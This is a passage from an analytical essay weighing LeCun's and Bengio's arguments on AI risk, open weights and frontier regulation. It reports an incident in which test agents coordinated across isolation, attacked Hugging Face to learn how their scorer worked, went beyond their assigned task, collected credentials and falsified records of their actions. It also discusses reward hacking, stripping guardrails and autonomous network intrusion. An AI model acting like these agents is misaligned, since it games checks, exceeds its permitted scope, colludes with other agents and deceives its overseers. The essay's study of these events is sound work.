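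This is a good argument against fearing a machine that hates people or enjoys power, but Russell didn't assume one. In the exchange reproduced by Parlons Futur, his robot had no emotions or survival instinct, only the goal of fetching coffee, and he said the result followed from simple mathematics. Bengio then asked LeCun for his response.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun also argued that the robot would no longer have a reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, so its owner could then switch it off. Engineers could also add new terms to the objective whenever they saw unforeseen behaviour. If a machine did turn dangerous, he said, a second machine built only to stop it would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

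The first reply works for a task that the robot can finish, but not for one that is endless or impossible. The second depends on the machine letting people change its objective, and Russell doubted that it would. The third is a prediction about a contest that nobody has yet seen.

In 2019 Bengio was hopeful but unsure, and he did not say that developers should avoid building agents. By 2025 he had made Russell's argument a main part of his own.

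### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Until recently both sides argued mostly from thought experiments and small tests. The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, began during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking skills. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the breach the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared, although the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

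The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had to use AI tools for much of the analysis and describe those tools as often unreliable, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

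Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had answers that would have passed, but they believed the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

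In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed the sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

The reports give LeCun a good deal of support. OpenAI had run the tests with reduced safeguards, and its staff had missed several warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the employees on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's security team repaired the affected system without understanding what the agents had used it for. Better isolation and a quicker response would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

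His claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is much harder to defend. Their task was to break into a particular piece of test software. One agent acknowledged this in its written reasoning, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (Hugging Face). Others joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their task. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

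LeCun could mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded, which is closer to the truth. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. On that reading, though, his description is very close to Bengio's account of how a reward that differs from what people want produces harmful behaviour. LeCun's reassurance from 2019, that the robot will lose interest once it has delivered the coffee, also doesn't apply to an impossible task, because the agent can never complete it.

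The agents' behaviour only partly fits the rest of Bengio's argument. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, information and access that might be useful later, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But some risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the group. Russell's robot, whose only goal is to fetch coffee, would not do that. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as a separate cause, one that neither side had emphasised much in 2019.

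Whether people lost control depends on how strictly one uses the phrase. For several days nobody restrained the agents, because nobody had understood what they were doing. But OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, and the agents did not prevent it. "Preview" is therefore a fair word for the breach, which was not the irreversible loss of control that Bengio fears most. LeCun's reading also becomes less reassuring as the agents improve. Joshua Saxe, a former Meta security specialist, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the capability of the models.

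The agents ran on language models, so they did not test either man's own design. Bengio's guardrail might have been good at recognising the danger, since breaking into another company's computers is plainly harmful and some of the agents had noted this. But a guardrail can block only the actions that reach it, and these agents had found routes that their developers did not know were open. It would also have needed a secure sandbox around it, and *AI Safety* accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component alongside independent checks and operational controls.

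## How does each view of AI lead to a policy?

LeCun and Bengio each need further premises to get from their technical views to their policies, and both have stated those premises in interviews, talks and papers. Even if LeCun is right that engineers can control objective-driven AI, publishing the weights of a powerful language model could still be a mistake. Bengio could be right about the risks of agents even if open weights are no worse than closed ones.

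### LeCun's argument for open release

1. Present models are too weak to be very dangerous. LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that they roughly repeat their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations he still called language models "not very smart" outside coding and mathematics, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).
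2. Capable systems will have a different design, which people can control. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he said that such systems should be safe "by design not by fine-tuning", unlike language models.
3. Defenders with good AI can deal with misuse. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told TIME. He wants release to be as wide as possible because he thinks this speeds up progress and so keeps the defenders ahead.
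4. Concentrated control of AI is the larger danger. LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, which would give the owners of those assistants great power over culture and politics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls this "a much bigger danger than everything else".
5. Duties on developers fall hardest on open release. In 2023 he told Hinton, Bengio and Russell that if governments regulated open-source AI, a few American and Chinese companies would take control, as The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports. He has also warned of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves (The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*).

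He concludes that developers should publish their weights, and that the law should regulate products and leave research and development alone.

The fifth premise is true of some duties but not others. A law that held developers responsible for everything users did with their models would be an expense for a company that hosts its model, but close to a ban on open release, because a developer cannot supervise downloaded copies. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, however, costs roughly the same whether the model is hosted or openly released.

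### Bengio's argument for precaution

6. Dangerous capability may come soon. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk, cited METR's finding that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Extending the trend gave human-level ability in about five years, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball.
7. Agents may pursue goals that nobody chose. He told the World Economic Forum that AI systems already have goals "that we did not put in".
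8. No known method reliably prevents this. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to set an agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour. In April 2026 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that companies were playing "a game of cat and mouse" with their models.
9. People can misuse released weights, and nobody can recall them. Once open models have dangerous abilities, he said in the 2025 talk, "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them".
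10. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm they may cause. A company that put safety first would fall out of the race, he told 80,000 Hours, so taking excessive risks is "locally rational".

Bengio concludes that governments should place duties on frontier developers in advance, make them liable for harm, and limit the release of dangerous models. He gets from his premises to this conclusion through the precautionary principle, under which people should act without waiting for proof when a harm could be extreme and nobody can estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists have applied the same principle to geoengineering and to research that makes viruses more dangerous.

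Bengio now holds the eighth premise in a weaker form. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that Bengio's research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He thinks a reliable method exists in theory, and he plans to extend it from the Predictor to a full agent with similar guarantees. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had no guarantee that the companies' present methods would fail, so he claims that nobody has shown they will succeed. This claim is much easier to defend than a prediction of failure, but it justifies new laws only for someone who also accepts the precautionary principle.

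### What LeCun's conclusion depends on

The models that LeCun wants developers to publish today lack the design he calls controllable, in which a planner's objective contains guardrails. Meta's Llama, which he championed, is a language model, and the planned product of Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues after leaving Meta, apparently is too. Tapestry's partners in different countries would train a shared model on their own data, exchange only the parameters, and let anyone fine-tune the result. Neither project includes such a planner. Only one premise on his list, that these models are weak, supports the claim that the models themselves are safe to publish.

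That premise won't hold indefinitely, as LeCun accepts. "Future systems are a different story," he told TIME. It is also in tension with Tapestry, since he hopes that a worldwide effort could surpass the best proprietary models, and an open model that good would be weak only if all frontier models were weak.

His exception for coding and mathematics creates another problem. He said at the United Nations that models can invent new things in those fields because a computer can check whether the answer is right. But hacking is largely coding, and an attacker can just as easily check whether a break-in worked. The exception therefore covers one of the main dangers people worry about, and the breach of Hugging Face shows that the worry is realistic.

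Controllability doesn't justify releasing powerful systems openly, because anyone who downloads a copy can delete its guardrails. LeCun doesn't really claim otherwise. When TIME asked whether open release would still be right as AI approached human level, he said that "the first-order answer is yes", and his reasons were democracy and cultural diversity, not controllability. So his case for publishing a powerful system depends on his third and fourth premises, that defenders will win and that concentrated control would be worse.

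Language models may also stop being weak before the new design is ready. LeCun said in 2026 that human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three years, but a model can be dangerous well before it reaches that level. If that happens, neither of his first two premises would give a reason to publish until the design is ready.

The premise about defenders gives only limited support to open release. Publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day, so the defenders' advantage has to come from elsewhere, such as the money, staff or computing power that a large bank has and a small-town hospital lacks. If the advantage is supposed to come from better models, defenders should get each new model first. For example, a developer could give software companies three months to use it to find and repair faults in their software before publishing the weights. LeCun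 wants attackers to "always trail behind", but immediate release reduces the defenders' lead, and faster progress for everyone does not by itself restore it.

TIME's interviewer made a related objection after LeCun compared good AI to the police and the army. They have a monopoly on force, the interviewer said, but nobody would have one in a world of open models. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere. This is a poor example for his side, because he went on to say that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

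LeCun's argument about concentrated power is stronger. It clearly supports having good open models, since a government or newspaper that depends on one foreign company is in a weak position. It less clearly supports opening the newest and most powerful model, because one that is a year behind could still serve a newspaper well. His answer, in the United Nations speech, is that "people will just use the best system that's around". If so, open models have to match the best closed ones or they will not protect anybody's independence. His case for open weights at the frontier therefore depends on a further premise about how people choose software.

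In the same speech he equated regulating access to AI with banning open source, and compared it to restricting the printing press. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers between a ban and unrestricted release, in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a risk assessment and on how safe the model has proved to be. It also finds that no common standard exists for deciding when to release an advanced model, so a regulator would have to create one.

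LeCun's confidence in engineering fits well with developer liability. Under negligence law, a company is at fault if it fails to take reasonable precautions. LeCun called the Hugging Face breach "totally preventable", which is close to what a claimant suing OpenAI would have to prove. If safe AI is ordinary engineering, as he says, then a developer that does the engineering badly should arguably pay for the damage.

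### What Bengio's conclusion depends on

Bengio's argument about agency applies to closed models as much as to open ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them on OpenAI's own systems, so nobody had to download any weights. If training can produce goals that nobody chose, that is a reason to regulate how companies train, test and contain their models, whether or not they publish the weights.

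The argument for limiting release depends on the ninth premise, about misuse and recall. Misuse could mean an ordinary crime such as fraud, or someone deliberately causing a loss of control. In his 2025 talk, Bengio mentioned people who might want humanity to disappear, and who could give powerful models goals opposed to ours "just by giving them the right instructions". That would not require an accident in training. The inability to recall published weights matters even if nobody is malicious, because a developer may discover a dangerous flaw only after release.

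The eighth premise, that no reliable safety method exists, is partly a reason for openness, because researchers outside the companies need models to study. Bengio said in the talk that open weights speed up safety research and that his own group uses them. LawZero may build its first guardrail by fine-tuning an open model, and it plans to compare small versions of Scientist AI with open models of the same size. A ban on all open weights would therefore damage his project. He said that openness was not "a black and white thing", and his premises support restricting open weights once models reach some level of dangerous capability.

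Precaution does not clearly favour closed models either. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. This concern is close to LeCun's fourth premise, and such a dictatorship would also be an extreme harm of unknown probability. Since both policies risk a harm of this kind, a rule of avoiding such harms cannot settle which one to adopt.

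Both risks arise because nobody can take back a copy of open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains that this makes open weights the only kind of AI a user can truly own, and also makes gatekeeping impossible. LeCun would spread power by giving everyone a copy, while Bengio would have several governments share control of the strongest systems. The ninth premise is a good reason to reject LeCun's remedy for very dangerous models, but nothing on Bengio's list shows that Bengio's remedy would work. When his interviewer objected that twenty governments could work together to oppress everyone else, Bengio replied that the coalition should begin with democracies and bind its members by a clear agreement.

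The tenth premise, about who bears the cost, leads most directly to a policy. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would earn an extra $1 billion by skipping three months of safety tests, but skipping them adds a 2% chance of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, which is more than the company would gain, so making it liable for all the damage would lead it to run the tests.

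Now suppose that skipping the tests adds only a 0.1% chance of damage, but the damage would be $10 trillion. The expected damage is larger, at $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it would skip the tests. Liability alone is too weak for the catastrophes Bengio fears most, so the law would also need a requirement that applies in advance.

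According to The Decoder, LeCun objected in 2023 that calls to regulate AI research imply that researchers are incompetent, reckless or worse. But even competent managers who dislike the risk may skip safety tests if they would otherwise lose customers to a rival that skips them. Bengio likewise blames competition rather than bad will.

### Would it be safe to publish Scientist AI?

Bengio's claim that a predictor without goals is safe covers only what the AI might do of its own accord, so it doesn't show that publishing the model would be safe. He told 80,000 Hours that the design gives no guarantee against bad people using the system, and that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could "just remove the guardrail".

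Anyone who had the files could probably remove the guardrail easily by deleting the code that compares the estimated risk with the limit. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said of other open models that people can remove the lines of code containing the safety conditions. Bengio and colleagues list designing biological weapons and writing propaganda among the possible misuses of an unguarded Scientist AI, and neither requires turning it into an agent.

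An honest user could also get a dangerous answer. The critical essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that if someone asked the system how to cure cancer, its steps might include building an agent to do the work. The guardrail is supposed to catch such an answer, so the objection is much more serious for a copy without the guardrail.

Publishing the planned agent would create another problem. Bengio considers a fully adversarial contest between an agent and a guardrail "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a clever enough agent will find the mistakes. He proposes training the two together so that the agent never learns to exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain. This works only if the developer controls both. Someone with the weights could train a new agent against the guardrail on a private computer and try as many attacks as needed.

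Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in the short term LawZero would release a small guardrail and its method of preparing training data. He did not say whether it would publish the weights of a full-strength Scientist AI. His premises imply that it should not, at least until someone finds a safeguard that still works after the weights are edited. He has said that a proven safe method would make regulation easier to pass but still necessary, because some companies would choose not to use the method.

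### Which premises support which policy?

Each premise in the table is assumed to be true and considered alone. Open release means publishing the weights of frontier models, liability means developers pay for harm their models cause, and licensing means developers need official permission to train or release a frontier model.

| Premise | Open release | Liability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present models are weak (LeCun) | For, while it remains true | Little need for it | Against |
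| 2. Capable systems will be controllable (LeCun) | No support, because users can remove the constraints | For, because harm is then preventable | Against, if developers would use the safe design anyway |
| 3. Defenders can deal with misuse (LeCun) | For, unless defenders need the model first | No bearing | Against |
| 4. Concentrated control is the larger danger (LeCun) | For | No bearing | Against, if only large companies could get a licence |
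| 5. Duties fall hardest on open release (LeCun) | For | Against, if it covers everything users do | Against |
| 6. Dangerous capability may come soon (Bengio) | Against, if premise 9 is also true | For, before the harm occurs | For |
| 7. Agents may pursue goals nobody chose (Bengio) | No bearing, because closed models may do so too | For | For |
| 8. No known method reliably prevents this (Bengio) | Mixed, because outside researchers need weights to study | For strict liability, which does not require fault | For |
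| 9. People can misuse weights, and nobody can recall them (Bengio) | Against | For, though the harm may be hard to trace to a model | For, at the point of release |
| 10. Developers do not bear the full cost of harm (Bengio) | No bearing | For | For, where the harm exceeds what a developer could pay |

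## Is AI still too weak to need frontier regulation?

LeCun's belief that present models are weak is also his main reason for thinking that laws on frontier models would be premature. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that regulating the leading models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. According to the copy of the interview on Today in the Markets, he called a debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He repeated the comparison in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that engineers first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts.

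These remarks contain two claims. The first is that AI can't yet do anything terrible, so no law is needed. The second is that truly capable AI will work differently from today's, so rules written now will be wrong for it. Either could be true without the other. If a language model can already break into a hospital's computers, the first claim is false, even if LeCun is right that more intelligent machines will need another design.

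### How his forecasts have fared

LeCun's bet that language models will disappear by mid-2028 is still open but looks poor. His claims about their abilities are easier to check. In 2023 he said they lacked planning and true reasoning, and he accused OpenAI and Google DeepMind of being "consistently over-optimistic", as The Decoder reported. A year later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that models only repeat their training data, and can seem to reason because they remember so much. Clark (2024) reproduces the passage in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*.

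Repeating memorised answers can't explain the results in mathematics. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It had also helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose answers it could not have memorised because nobody had found them. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and used fewer actions than the benchmark's human baseline on 96% of the levels. These games test the ability to learn something new, which is closer than mathematics to what LeCun had in mind when he talked about cats.

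Software shows the same trend over a longer period. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, times skilled people on a set of programming, machine-learning and security tasks. It uses these times to estimate a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. The model usually works several times faster than a person. The horizon was about 2.3 hours for GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. It was 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

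Even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because a model released in February already had a horizon of about 12 hours.

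LeCun has two fair replies. The first is that he now makes an exception for coding and mathematics, and that models are still weaker elsewhere. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), an update from METR, gives him some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

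His other reply is that the best systems have added search and are no longer pure language models. His forecast about pure language models may therefore still be right, but that doesn't help legislators much, because they need to know what the systems on sale can do. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that how an AI achieves something does not change the risk.

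### The hacking results of December 2026

The strongest evidence against the claim about danger comes from the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as a target for AI hackers. In April 2026, a model had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute meant Zero Energy to be far harder. It spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many of the usual recommendations for defence, and left no deliberate way in.

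GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in the UK's hardest cyber test on all 12 of its attempts, without human help, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, the version before it, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newest model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen in its earlier tests. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

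The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. With the safeguards off, the result shows what the model can do, but not what a customer could get it to do.

The absence of defenders may matter more than the setup error. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 52% on evasion, presumably the skill an intruder needs when defenders are watching, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded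 against fully hardened ones.

OpenAI's own assessment is at least as serious. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its highest level, and the institute said its own results supported that rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

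So the claim about danger was false for hacking by December 2026. LeCun could answer that his 2023 remark was about human extinction, which is far worse than a break-in to a company's network. But he uses the weakness of present models to oppose duties on frontier developers in general. A government may want a company to check before release whether its new model can break into banks, even if it doesn't believe AI will cause human extinction.

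### Does AI need to understand the physical world?

LeCun now argues that language models don't understand the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said they handle sequences of symbols well, but a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers such models a dead end. According to Digital Watch, he had explained a year earlier that he meant a dead end only as a route to superintelligence.

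Robotics results from 2026 partly support him. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task ten more times in rooms it had not seen.

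GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts between them, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

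A system with no grasp of the physical world could hardly have learned to walk a robot through an unfamiliar room after five attempts. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) also describes a surprising result with a real robot. An OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth try it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Still, robots' difficulty with dishes and laundry suggests that LeCun is right about a real weakness. One robotics executive expects humanoids to do most general tasks from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but thinks they will take much longer to become useful at home (*Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year*, AsiaOne, 2026).

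Language models' poor grasp of the physical world matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. It hardly matters for hacking, because the target is software. A language model knows less than a cat about how to land on a shelf, but it doesn't need that knowledge to steal a password.

Biological harm is less clear-cut. A language model can't grow or handle an organism, but it would only need to give a malicious person good enough advice to do so. LeCun's argument has some force here, because much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A model that knows biology only from text might leave out what a beginner needs. But it could still help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill and may lack only a piece of knowledge.

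Physical ability matters most in the extreme case that Bengio worries about, where an AI system gets rid of humanity. The system would need robots to keep its power stations and computers running. Bengio accepted in 2024 that robotics lagged well behind, but argued that an AI does not need every human ability to become dangerous. If an AI matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, which could speed up research on everything else, including robotics.

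METR's November results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that good research needs. But Newsroom America reported that a METR study earlier that month suggested AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, weak robotics may not protect people for long.

### How far AI could advance while legislators work

Bengio's main reply to the claim that regulation is premature applies even if present models are not dangerous. In his 2024 essay, he agreed that the dialogue systems of the time reasoned and planned less well than people, and that progress might stall for decades. But he argued that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and that laws, regulators and treaties take many years to set up, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious will act too late.

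The size of the problem depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every $d$ months, and a law takes 24 months from the first draft to the day it takes effect, which is quick by Bengio's reckoning. In that time the length grows by a factor of

$$2^{24/d}$$

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 7 months since 2019, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. According to Metavert, METR's data file of October 2026 gave a doubling time of 129 days for models released after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The November update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The table starts from a model that can complete five-hour tasks, as the best models could in November 2025.

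| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Five-hour tasks become |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 11 times | 54 hours |
| 158 days (slow end of METR's interval) | 25 times | 123 hours |
| 129 days (METR's estimate, October 2026) | 50 times | 250 hours |
| 4 months (possible trend in 2024) | 64 times | 320 hours |
| 104 days (fast end of METR's interval) | 130 times | 650 hours |

If METR's October estimate is right, AI that could do an afternoon's work when legislators started on a law could do about six weeks' work by the time they finished. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take an expert 100 hours. To have a law in force by then, legislators would have to start when AI could manage only two-hour tasks, even though LeCun would be right that AI was still too weak to be dangerous.

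If a government had begun work on a law in October 2023, when LeCun made his remark about jets, and the law had taken two years, it would have taken effect in October 2025, nine months before the breach of Hugging Face. If the government had waited until April 2026, when a model first beat the British institute's weaker network, the law would take effect in April 2028. A model had beaten the hardened network too by mid-November 2026, about seven months after that first success.

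The arithmetic assumes that the trend continues, and the time horizon is an imperfect measure of what matters:

- It covers mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it has found similar growth in several of them.
- It counts success half the time. The length of task that recent models complete four times out of five is roughly four to ten times shorter.
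- METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating has made this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted it as success, and METR trusted neither figure.
- Doubling the length of a task does not always make it equally harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI finds tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes almost equally difficult. The best models passed through roughly that range in 2024, so part of the rapid growth that year may have been easy.

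The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Because growth depends exponentially on the doubling time, a 10% change would turn the 50-fold growth into anything from 35-fold to 78-fold, but every plausible figure is large.

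A model that can do tasks 50 times longer is not necessarily 50 times more dangerous. METR's measure doesn't include a threshold at which models become dangerous, and that threshold probably differs between fraud, hacking and biology. The calculation is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show how strict the law should be.

### Would early rules be the wrong rules?

Rapid progress supports LeCun's claim about design. If AI changes so much in two years, a detailed law may be out of date on the day it takes effect. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly objects to certifying a model once, before release, because nobody can predict what the model might do with a tool that does not yet exist. The commentary recommends continuously evaluating systems in use, so it argues for a different kind of regulation.

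The history of aviation also supports LeCun less than his comparison suggests. In 1926, a year after the date he chose, the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. The first jet airliner, the Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue in their pressurised cabins. Nobody in 1926 could have written a good rule to prevent this, but by the time jets arrived, governments already had inspectors, accident investigators and the power to ground aircraft.

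Aviation also had far more time. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, halving roughly every seven and a half years. It adds that aviation has one outcome to track, whether people landed safely, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

Whether a rule stays useful when AI designs change depends on what it covers. A law that told developers how to filter the text in a language model's training data would be of little use for a system that learned mostly from video. A duty to test whether a new system can break into a hardened network would still be useful. The British institute could connect an objective-driven system to Zero Energy just as it connected GPT-6.2 Astra, without needing to know how the system worked.

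## What changes when a powerful model's weights are released?

A test for hacking ability is useful only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that hosts its model can restrict or withdraw it at any time, but it can't take back weights it has published, so it has to learn of any danger before releasing them.

### What a host can do

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers worked for the Chinese state and broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection of similar attacks.

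Anthropic could have done none of this if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers. Automated filters can screen requests to a hosted model, and staff can spot patterns across many accounts. Closing an account delays an attacker, even one who later opens another. A publisher of weights can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

Other companies often host open models and can also monitor their customers, but criminals can avoid these companies by running the model themselves. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

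Hosting a model doesn't prevent all misuse, and it didn't prevent the 2025 attacks. Some people also want open weights because nobody can withdraw them. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that no company can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on the user's own computer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, finds that open weights have significant benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also finds that nobody can recall released weights, that safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use the models without being monitored. This makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace.

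### What marginal risk means

Losing these powers matters only if the model helps people do harm they could not otherwise do. Misuse uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a model gives a person. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models, tools and information.

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into a company. Ten of them could do it with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, and 12 could do it with a hosted model that refuses most of their requests. If a new open model raises the number to 40, its release enables 28 more people to break in. But if people can already download another model that lets 38 of them succeed, the release enables only two more, even though the new model is equally capable in both cases.

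*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, as of early 2024, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, against which there are few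 good defences.

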